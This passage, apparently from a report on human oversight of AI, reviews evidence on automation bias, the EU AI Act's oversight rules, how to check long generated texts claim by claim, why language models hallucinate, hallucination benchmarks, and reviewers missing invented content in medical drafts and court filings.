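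HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes another hiring experiment, in which people's choices reflected the racial bias in simulated AI recommendations. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so a biased suggestion was especially hard to reject because nothing in their qualifications contradicted it.

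### Are people and AI better together?

An organisation may care more about whether final decisions improve than about how many errors the reviewer catches. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, where *g* is the gap between two groups in standard deviations) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23).

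The average combines very different results, depending on whether the people or the AI did better alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). When the people were better, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI and 69% for the two together. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

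Neither explanations nor displayed confidence had a significant effect across these experiments. The newer *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI. It found that people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by a similar amount (*g* = −0.35). In this analysis, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working without AI. That may only mean people followed a good AI more often, and the researchers treat the result as exploratory. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers made only small checks.

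Results have been better in breast cancer screening under working conditions. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

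The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial established that the rate was no worse with AI, not that it was lower, so the headline of AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* overstates the result. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with AI, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

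MASAI measured the results of the whole screening procedure, including the decision to use a second radiologist only for the mammograms the AI scored as highest risk. It did not measure how often radiologists rejected a wrong AI score, so it doesn't contradict the mammography experiment. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, unlike in the abstention systems described earlier, where nobody checks a confident prediction.

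### Why the results differ

The experiments set people quite different tasks, even though all of them involved reviewing a label, a score or a recommendation.

| Study | What the reviewer had besides the AI's output | How often the AI was wrong | Did the reviewer judge first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | The call and the county's records | Most scores were right or nearly right | Not required |
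| Dratsch and colleagues | The mammogram | 12 of the last 40 cases | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | The model's inputs, plus one more fact in half of the groups | 25% of cases | Yes |
| Buçinca and colleagues | A photo of the meal | 25% of cases | In one of the designs |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | The applicants' details | One of the two AIs was biased by design | Stated general preferences only |

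The hotline staff had the best independent information. They could hear the caller and open the correct records, even when a fault had made the tool read a zero and spoiled its score. Zhang's participants mostly had the same facts as the model and tended to struggle with the same cases. But information alone isn't enough. Everyone in the meal experiment could see the photo, yet those who were shown a suggestion mostly failed to use the photo.

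Practice may be part of the explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the hotline staff had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They ask whether people hired later, who have always worked with a score, would do as well. They could not test this because they were analyzing one county's past decisions and had no way to vary the conditions.

Reviewers' ability to catch errors also depends on how common the errors are, and most experiments make them much more common than they would be in a useful product. A reviewer who sees a wrong suggestion every fourth time has a chance to become suspicious. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that more accurate AI gives people less reason to make an effort, and tested this with 181 professional recruiters who reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés. Recruiters with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than those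 with the worse one. Laboratory studies may therefore overstate how often reviewers catch errors in reliable systems, although people may also take more care over a real child or patient than over an experimental task.

Medical experiments also often include a higher proportion of disease cases than doctors see in practice. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied radiologists reading a set of mammograms in which half showed cancer. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has it. A radiologist who expects cancer in half the images may read a doubtful shadow differently from one who expects to see cancer once a day.

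The evidence for having reviewers make their own judgement before they see the AI's output is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. Zhang's participants always judged first, and the confidence score still didn't make them more accurate. In the meal experiment, answering first worked about as well as waiting for half a minute. A first judgement gives the reviewer something to compare with the AI's output, but the comparison helps only if the reviewer drew on some knowledge that the AI lacks.

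Zhang's participants received feedback after every case, but it did not help them either. In half an hour, it could teach them little about incomes that the model had not already learned. In many real jobs, feedback reveals only one kind of mistake. An investigator's visit can show that a hotline worker was wrong to send someone, but no visit follows when the worker dismisses a call. The refund desk has the opposite problem, because honest customers complain about refusals but successful fraudsters keep quiet. Professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre complained that they got no feedback on the AI's performance or their own.

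### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law assumes that people can do this work if the system and the employer equip them for it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

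- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The provider must build the necessary oversight measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. Article 26 requires that organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where the two-person check is disproportionate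 under EU or national law.

The EU Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed these duties (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety legislation.

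The experiments support some items on this list more than others. The power to override is clearly necessary, and the hotline staff used it well in many cases. Awareness of automation bias looks like a much weaker protection. The Joint Research Centre warned its participants about the generic AI, but the AI still changed whom they chose. Mitchell and colleagues observe that governance frameworks describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they can realistically do it at each decision. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary of the Joint Research Centre experiment, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. It recommends clearer guidelines on when to override, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases.

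### Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms. A requirement for human oversight reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a tool it could not otherwise justify. If the tool then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

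Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, rather than let the algorithms run without human oversight. He thinks the public should then be able to review and approve that justification before the agency adopts the tool.

The hotline study is the best evidence against a sweeping version of Green's first claim. Its staff made up for many wrong scores, and full automation would have acted on all of them. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that such errors are always possible, so designers should strengthen people's ability to find and correct them. This is a reason to keep the reviewer, but it is compatible with Green's demand for evidence. Allegheny County could cite its trained staff, their access to information besides the score, and their record of sensible overrides, all of which would be missing at an agency that gives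 its staff only a score and two minutes per case.

Others accept much of the evidence and try to fix oversight. The four conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues imply that a reviewer who fails may have lacked power, information, self-control or motivation, which an employer can often supply. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Johann Laux (2023) agrees that overseers are unreliable and draws on democratic theory to propose rules for the institutions around them. Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend that institutions stop relying on individual overseers and use an integrated system that checks the overseers' decisions too.

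Green's second claim is harder to test with experiments, because it concerns what agencies and vendors do once the law lets them point to a human reviewer. Robodebt, where staff could override debt notices but had targets that rewarded issuing them, fits his description well. A single scandal doesn't show how often oversight rules encourage agencies to adopt bad systems, and some might have adopted them anyway. But the possibility is a strong reason to ask for measured detection and false-alarm rates before accepting a reviewer as a safeguard. An agency could measure both by planting known errors among ordinary cases, as in the teaching-video study.

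## What has to be checked in a long generated output?

A fraud score gives the retailer's employee one thing to check. The drafted reply about the missing coat contains a date, a sum, a deadline, a policy clause and an offer, each of which may be right or wrong. The reviewer has to find and fix the faulty parts rather than accept or reject the whole reply, and there is no single correct reply to compare it with. The reviewer also has to check for omissions. If the policy obliges customers to report a parcel that turns up later and the draft leaves this out, the reply is inadequate even if every sentence in it is true.

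### Kinds of hallucination

Suppose the retailer gives a model its delivery policy, the order and the courier's record. The draft promises the refund within five working days although the policy allows ten, which contradicts a supplied source. It offers a $20 voucher that appears in none of the documents, so the offer is unsupported. It mentions a courier strike that never took place, which is a false claim about the world. It also cites section 4.2 of a policy that ends at section 4.1, so the reference is invented.

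An employee with the policy open can check the deadline and the section number in a minute. Checking the strike requires outside evidence, and checking the voucher requires a colleague who knows whether anyone approved it.

If a manager did approve the voucher, the offer is true but has no basis in the documents, and definitions of hallucination disagree about such cases. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) focuses on plausible falsehoods and describes two types of hallucination: intrinsic ones, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or external reality. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses a different test, which is whether either the supplied documents or the model's learned knowledge supports a statement. It excludes faulty reasoning and errors from outdated training data. Reviewers have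 to check for those errors too, because a customer who receives last year's refund limit is misinformed whether or not the error counts as a hallucination.

*HalluWorld* (2026) defines hallucination as contradicting a reference world, and adds a rule for which source prevails when sources conflict. The refund desk needs such a rule too. If the courier's record shows a delivery and the customer denies it, whether the sentence "your coat never arrived" is an error depends on which of them the retailer believes.

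A real reference can also fail to support the claim attached to it. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model correctly cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of factual test questions, but said the questions covered time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Such errors outnumbered faulty references across all the models and subjects that Fan and colleagues tested. On questions about research papers, web search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% still had content that the source did not support. A reviewer who only confirms that a cited page exists would miss most of these errors.

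### Checking one claim at a time

Researchers usually check a long text by splitting it into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own. Min and colleagues published an early version of this method, FActScore, in 2023. It compares each claim with a knowledge source. Researchers typically apply it to narrow tasks such as biographies, according to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026). A later test, WildHallucinations, added many subjects that Wikipedia does not cover, according to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026).

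The method works the same way on part of the refund reply:

> We are sorry that the coat you ordered on May 3 never arrived. Under section 4.2 of our delivery policy, we refund lost parcels in full. You will receive $180 within five working days, along with a $20 voucher.

The reviewer first splits the passage into separate claims and rewords each one so that it makes sense alone. The reviewer leaves out the apology because it is neither true nor false, but may still object to its tone. The reviewer then looks for evidence on each claim and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

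| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The customer ordered the coat on May 3 | The order has that date | Supported |
| The coat never arrived | The courier's record stops at "out for delivery" | Unverifiable |
| The delivery policy has a section 4.2 | The policy ends at section 4.1 | Contradicted |
| The retailer refunds lost parcels in full | Section 3 of the policy | Supported |
| The refund is $180 | The order total is $180 | Supported |
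| The refund will arrive within five working days | The policy allows ten | Contradicted |
| The customer will receive a $20 voucher | No document mentions one | Unverifiable |

The passage's error rate depends on how the reviewer treats the two unverifiable claims. Leaving them out gives two errors in five claims, or 40%. Counting them as errors gives four in seven, or 57%.

The verdict on a claim also depends on how thoroughly someone looks for evidence. SAFE, a widely used automated checker, runs five web searches per claim but reads only the short search-result snippets. Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE can therefore mark a true claim as unsupported when the evidence is in a table or footnote further down the page. Their own checker opens the cited pages and PDFs, extracts the relevant passages, and gives separate verdicts on the reference and the content. It agreed with human annotators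 on 87.9% of the content verdicts, compared with 81.8% for SAFE.

Thorough checking takes people a long time. The two human annotators, both postgraduates, needed around ten hours to extract and judge just over 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. They had to understand the papers before they could tell whether a claim matched them. Even then, they disagreed on 7.5% of the content verdicts.

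Splitting an output into separate claims can also hide an error in how they are connected. In "We are refunding you because you are a loyal customer", it may be true both that the retailer is refunding the customer and that the customer is loyal. But if the retailer refunds everyone whose parcel is lost, loyalty is not the reason for the refund. A reviewer has to check the connection as a separate claim.

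Checking a draft claim by claim cannot reveal omissions, because the reviewer looks only at what the draft says. Precision is the share of the draft's claims that are correct, and recall is the share of required points that it contains. If the policy requires the reply to make five points and the draft correctly makes four of them and nothing else, its precision is 100% and its recall is 80%. To notice the missing point, the reviewer needs a list of all five taken from the policy.

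Fan and colleagues note that a model can raise its precision by making fewer and less informative claims. In most subjects, they sample up to five claims from each answer, which makes the models easier to compare but does not measure what the answers left out. They also describe KnowMT-Bench, a test that checks whether answers contain required facts.

### Forty claims at 98% each

A model that gets 98% of its claims right sounds reliable. But if a reply contains 40 claims and errors are independent, the probability that the whole reply is correct is

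0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45.

More than half of such replies would contain at least one error, and the average reply would contain 0.8 errors. For 95% of the replies to be error-free, each claim would need about a 99.9% chance of being right.

However, one error in a text can lead to others, because a model writes each sentence based on what it has already written. An invented policy clause may lead to a wrong deadline, a wrong amount and wrong instructions for claiming the money. In conversations of three questions and answers, Fan and colleagues found that 3–20% of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared later. Hallucination rates tended to rise as the conversation went on in subjects that required citations, but they fell in coding, probably because the later questions were narrower.

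Clustering of this kind changes how many replies contain errors, even if the total number of errors stays the same. Suppose 100 replies make 40 claims each, and 80 of the 4,000 claims are false. If the errors are independent, about 45 replies have none. If the errors come in groups of four, with each group caused by one invented clause, at most 20 replies are affected and at least 80 have none. A reviewer who finds one false claim in a reply therefore has good reason to recheck everything that follows from it.

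The arithmetic also explains why a model's error rates per claim and per response can differ so much. According to Aigazine's report on an OpenAI system card, 0.8% of claims by GPT-5.2 Thinking are incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contain a major error. If errors were independent, seven or eight claims per response would produce that gap, though the two figures may not count quite the same errors.

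### Why models state falsehoods with confidence

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. They compare writing with the easier task of recognising whether a statement is valid, and show that pretraining produces errors even if the text contains none.

They imagine a test in which half of the statements are true ones from the training data and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test if its answer is "valid" whenever it gives a statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Its rate of mistakes on the test, err_IIV (for "Is-It-Valid"), then sets a lower limit on how often it produces errors when writing:

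err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements and δ measures the model's miscalibration, which Kalai and colleagues argue is small after pretraining. A person's birthday has one valid date and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is only 1/364. A model that misjudges 10% of the birthday statements on the test will therefore be wrong in nearly 20% or more of the birthday statements it writes.

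A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday that way. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays after pretraining. The retailer's delivery policy may not appear in the training data at all. A model writing about it without the document can only produce a clause that resembles other retailers' policies.

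Hallucination is still avoidable, because a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. The second part of the argument is about post-training, when developers refine the model and could teach it to decline to answer. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent benchmarks that score this way, including GPQA and SWE-bench.

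If a wrong answer lost one point, a guess with probability *p* of being right would score *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.5. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring along these lines. They argue that adding a few tests for hallucination will achieve little while the others still reward guessing.

The lower limit is a mathematical result. The claim about benchmarks is a plausible account of developers' incentives, but it isn't backed by an experiment that isolates their effect. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite work in which post-training reduced some hallucinations, such as common misconceptions. It is unclear how much of a model's guessing comes from benchmark scores and how much from users and raters who prefer a definite answer.

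In an experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and others made up. The models hallucinated more often about the obscure items than about the made-up ones, which they were more likely to decline to answer questions about. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves some traces in the training data, enough to make a guess worthwhile but too few to make it reliable. For a reviewer, the riskiest claims may therefore be details about real things that few people have written about.

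### Estimating confidence in generated text

Reviewers would know where to look first if each claim had a calibrated confidence, in the sense used earlier for fraud scores. Language models do not produce these confidences automatically, but developers can estimate them in at least three ways.

One is to use the probabilities that the model computes as it writes. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a 2023 paper by Kalai and Vempala, describes a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or other strings of characters. The probability of a sequence is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it:

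P(*t*₁ … *t*ₘ) = P(*t*₁) × P(*t*₂ | *t*₁) × … × P(*t*ₘ | *t*₁ … *t*ₘ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives the words "within five working days" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, which multiply to 0.34. The 0.5 for "five" is useful to a reviewer if the main alternative was "ten". The 0.8 for "working" probably only means that "business" would have been just as suitable. The product combines uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording, and it also shrinks as sentences get longer.

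These probabilities describe which words are likely to come next, so a common falsehood can have a high probability. In the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper, "calibrated" means that a model's probabilities match how often things appear in text. They show that a model can be calibrated in this sense and still have to hallucinate.

Another way is to ask the model for a percentage next to each claim. This takes little extra compute, and developers can test whether the percentages are calibrated, as they would with a fraud score. But the percentage is itself generated text. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that training on human ratings rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct, and that fine-tuning often makes a model's probabilities look more certain. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew.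 In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The disagreement between those dates is itself a warning, and a third method makes use of it. The developer asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates the semantic entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers with meaning *k*. "Five working days" and "5 business days" belong in the same group, which removes the problem of wording. If ten answers about the refund deadline all mean the same thing, *H* is 0. If six give five days, three give ten days and one gives 48 hours, *H* is about 0.90. For the three birthdays it is ln 3, or about 1.10, the highest value that three answers can have.

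Whole letters would differ from each other for harmless reasons, so a developer would ask the model about one claim at a time. This requires a query for every repetition of every claim.

Semantic entropy cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 every time, although there is only one. If it had always answered 2, the entropy would have been zero. The entropy would also be zero for the deadline if the retailer had supplied an outdated policy and the model had copied the old deadline into every draft.

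With any of these methods, combining the results into one score for the whole reply hides what a reviewer most needs to know, which is where an error is likely. Suppose 39 claims have a confidence of 0.99 and one has 0.30. The average is 0.97, almost the same as for a reply in which all 40 claims have 0.97, so the reviewer can't tell from the average that one claim needs checking first. RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs that people annotated for hallucinations, is more useful here because its labels mark individual words. Scores for whole texts have another weakness. *Response drift across frontier large language models* found that automated similarity scores understated, by a factor of up to 28, the differences in fidelity that human evaluators saw between models.

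### Hallucination rates in 2026

Published hallucination rates for recent models range from a few per cent to well over half, largely because the tests count different things.

The newest figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which launched in October 2026 and tests how well models recall facts. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%, although only 10 of its 70 attempts were wrong.

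HalluHard's questions cover law, research, medicine and coding, and are designed to require details that are hard to find. Vectara, which sells a hallucination detector, has models summarise more than 7,700 articles and uses that detector to give each summary one score between 0 and 1.

| Test | What the rate is a share of | What counts as a hallucination | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 (October 2026) | Questions not answered correctly | A wrong answer | Gemini 4 Argon 4%, Gemini 4 Carbon 11%, Command A+ 14% |
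| HalluHard (February 2026) | Claims, or whole responses for code | A faulty reference or unsupported content; for code, an invented package or function | With web search: Claude Opus 4.5 30.2%, GPT-5.2 Thinking 38.2% |
| Vectara (late 2025) | Summaries, without refusals | A detector score below 0.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 3.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 13.6% |

The AA-Omniscience results in the table are the three lowest. They show that developers can make models that seldom guess, but a model with a low rate does not necessarily know much. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined most questions.

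A model can know a lot and still guess. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the October version, at 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its scale implies, the model got about 22% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, would then be about 69%.

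HalluHard reports a hallucination rate of 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, or 53.8% without web search, while Aigazine reports OpenAI's figure of 0.8% for the same model. Much of the gap arises because HalluHard is difficult, whereas OpenAI's prompts resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. These models date from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to the best systems of October 2026, but they show how much the rate can change with the questions.

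Vectara's task is the closest to drafting a refund reply, because the model has to stay within the documents it receives. Vectara found higher hallucination rates for longer articles. One possible reason is that Vectara limits each summary to 20% of the article's length, so longer articles allow longer summaries, with more claims that can be wrong. A single score below 0.5 does not show how many claims failed or how serious the errors were.

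*HalluWorld* tests models in artificial settings such as chess and grid-based worlds, where the researchers know every fact. The leading models made hardly any mistakes about what they could observe directly, but they still made some about what they had seen earlier and what would follow from an action. A model that quotes a policy correctly at the top of a long document may therefore misstate it by the end.

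### Code

A generated program also contains many parts that can be wrong, but a reviewer can run it. Fan and colleagues looked for commands to install nonexistent packages, imports of invented packages or functions, and calls to functions that do not exist or do not accept the given inputs. Invented function calls were the most common of these errors. They judged each response as a whole because a function that looks invented may be defined a few lines earlier. Without web search, 25.7% of Claude Opus 4.5's coding responses and 32.2% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's contained at least one such error.

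Running the program will usually expose an invented function, but only if the run reaches the line that calls it. Developers therefore write unit tests, small automated checks that a piece of code gives the expected result for chosen inputs. For a function that pays refunds, a test might confirm that refunding a $180 order produces a payment of $180. The function could pass this test and still pay the refund twice when an employee clicks twice, or store the customer's card number in a file that anyone at the company can open.

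Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers who oversaw coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. This is especially risky when the model also wrote the tests. If the model misread the refund deadline as five days, its test may also check for five days, and the code will pass. A reviewer has to compare both the code and the test with the policy to find the mistake.

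## Do reviewers catch invented content?

Reviewers have to find the errors in a letter by reading it, because they can't run it like code to see whether it works. In an experiment, primary-care doctors missed most of the errors.

### Doctors and AI drafts

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment that Biro and colleagues published in 2025. Twenty doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, a doctor missed two thirds of these faulty drafts. Each was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Even so, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

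Because there were only four faulty drafts, a different choice of errors could have changed the result considerably. But the type of error may matter less than expected. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that doctors in a planted-error study by Biro's group caught omissions about as often as objective errors, even though an omission leaves nothing on the page to check.

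*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real-world pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use. But researchers often measure this editing by how many characters changed or how long the message was. A doctor who shortens a draft and softens its tone has edited it heavily by both measures, but may still have left a wrong dose in it.

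Hospitals also use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note for a clinician to sign. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited 565 notes from three commercial scribes and confirmed at least one failure in 31.3% of them. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, where none can have taken place. On a sample of the notes, the failure rate ranged from 28% to 97% depending on what counted as a failure. These figures describe the drafts that clinicians receive, so they don't measure how many of the failures clinicians catch.

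Cardiologists seem to have done better in a randomised trial of AMIE, an experimental medical language model. Nine general cardiologists assessed 107 patients with suspected heart muscle disease, with and without the model's help, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*. The trial's own report, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, says they found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the model's responses. It concludes that cardiologists overseeing the model identify most hallucinations, and that their assessments contain fewer errors overall than those made without it.

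The cardiologists themselves reported the 6.5%, however, so it leaves out any hallucinations they overlooked. Biro's doctors faced errors the researchers already knew about, so their detection rate is more trustworthy. The trial is better evidence on the final assessments, which can improve even if the cardiologists miss some hallucinations.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, diagnoses suggested by a language model improved the performance of less experienced doctors but not of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of that improvement, and extra reasoning from the model did not restore it.

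### What readers can tell from the text alone

Unlike doctors, who can draw on their training, most of the 301 participants in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) had no special knowledge of the subject. They read questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, answered between 50% and 63% of the questions correctly.

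Participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that the models' explanations did not convey.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but were no better at telling which answers were correct. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

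*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which 5,151 people each saw a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some of the wrong answers contained serious errors, such as telling people to water a snake plant every day or multiplying force by mass, instead of dividing, to get an acceleration. Yet participants rated the accuracy of wrong answers at 3.63 on average, compared with 3.78 for correct ones, a gap of only 0.16 standard deviations.

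Many participants also saw a sign that the chatbot had high or low confidence in its answer, which the researchers had assigned regardless of whether the answer was correct. Answers shown with high confidence received an average rating of 3.77, compared with 3.62 for those shown with low confidence, so stated confidence affected ratings about as much as correctness did.

### References that few people open

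References should help readers catch invented content by giving them somewhere to check. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to relevant web pages, while others saw citations that the researchers had drawn at random from earlier participants' questions.

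Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Participants could see a citation's web address by hovering over it, but did so for just under 10% of the answers that had citations (193 of 1,976). Those who checked trusted the answers less. The check may have exposed a bad citation, or people may check when they already have doubts.

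Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that references raised trust just as much when they were broken or hallucinated as when they were valid. They showed AI search results on topics such as gun control and vaccines to 4,927 people in the United States. Ding's random pages may have been easier to spot because their addresses were obviously unrelated to the question, whereas an invented reference usually looks relevant.

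Both experiments measured trust in answers that participants had no duty to check. Lawyers must check the briefs they sign and can be fined if they don't, so court filings show what happens when the stakes are higher.

### Court filings and other published errors

The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin maintains a database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material. He includes a case if the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, with a few exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He does not count fake citations from other sources. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in December 2025. On October 12, 2026, the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026).

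Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 documented errors. Of these, 53% were citations of cases that do not exist, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. A lawyer can find invented cases by looking them up, but has to read the real ones to find misrepresentations and false quotations. Self-represented litigants were behind 60% of the US cases, so much of the data concerns people who may never have learned how to look up a judgment.

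*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana sanctioned a lawyer whose brief contained seven invented or misrepresented quotations. A law clerk had caught fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them, assumed that it had, and filed the result without reading it or having anyone else review it.

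Judges have signed invented material too. In October 2026, a US appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi judge whose order cited a nonexistent decision, quoted invented passages of legislation and relied on declarations by fictitious people. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a law clerk had used an AI tool and that, according to the district court, the draft should never have gone on the docket.

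In 2025, Deloitte corrected a report it had delivered to the Australian government after an outside academic pointed out references to works that did not exist. Authors and peer reviewers have also missed invented references in research that was then published.

These cases prove that review can fail even where a single search would expose the error and the author's reputation is at stake. They cannot show how often it fails, because nobody counts the documents that someone checked and corrected in time. The number of known cases is roughly

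*K* = *N* × *e* × (1 − *d*) × *q*,

where *N* is the number of AI-assisted filings, *e* the share whose drafts contain invented material, *d* the share of those that the author corrects before filing, and *q* the share of the remainder that a court notices and writes about. Suppose *e* is 10% and *q* is 50%. If there are 100,000 filings and authors correct 90% of the faulty drafts, the database gains 500 cases. If there are 50,000 filings and authors correct only 80%, it also gains 500.

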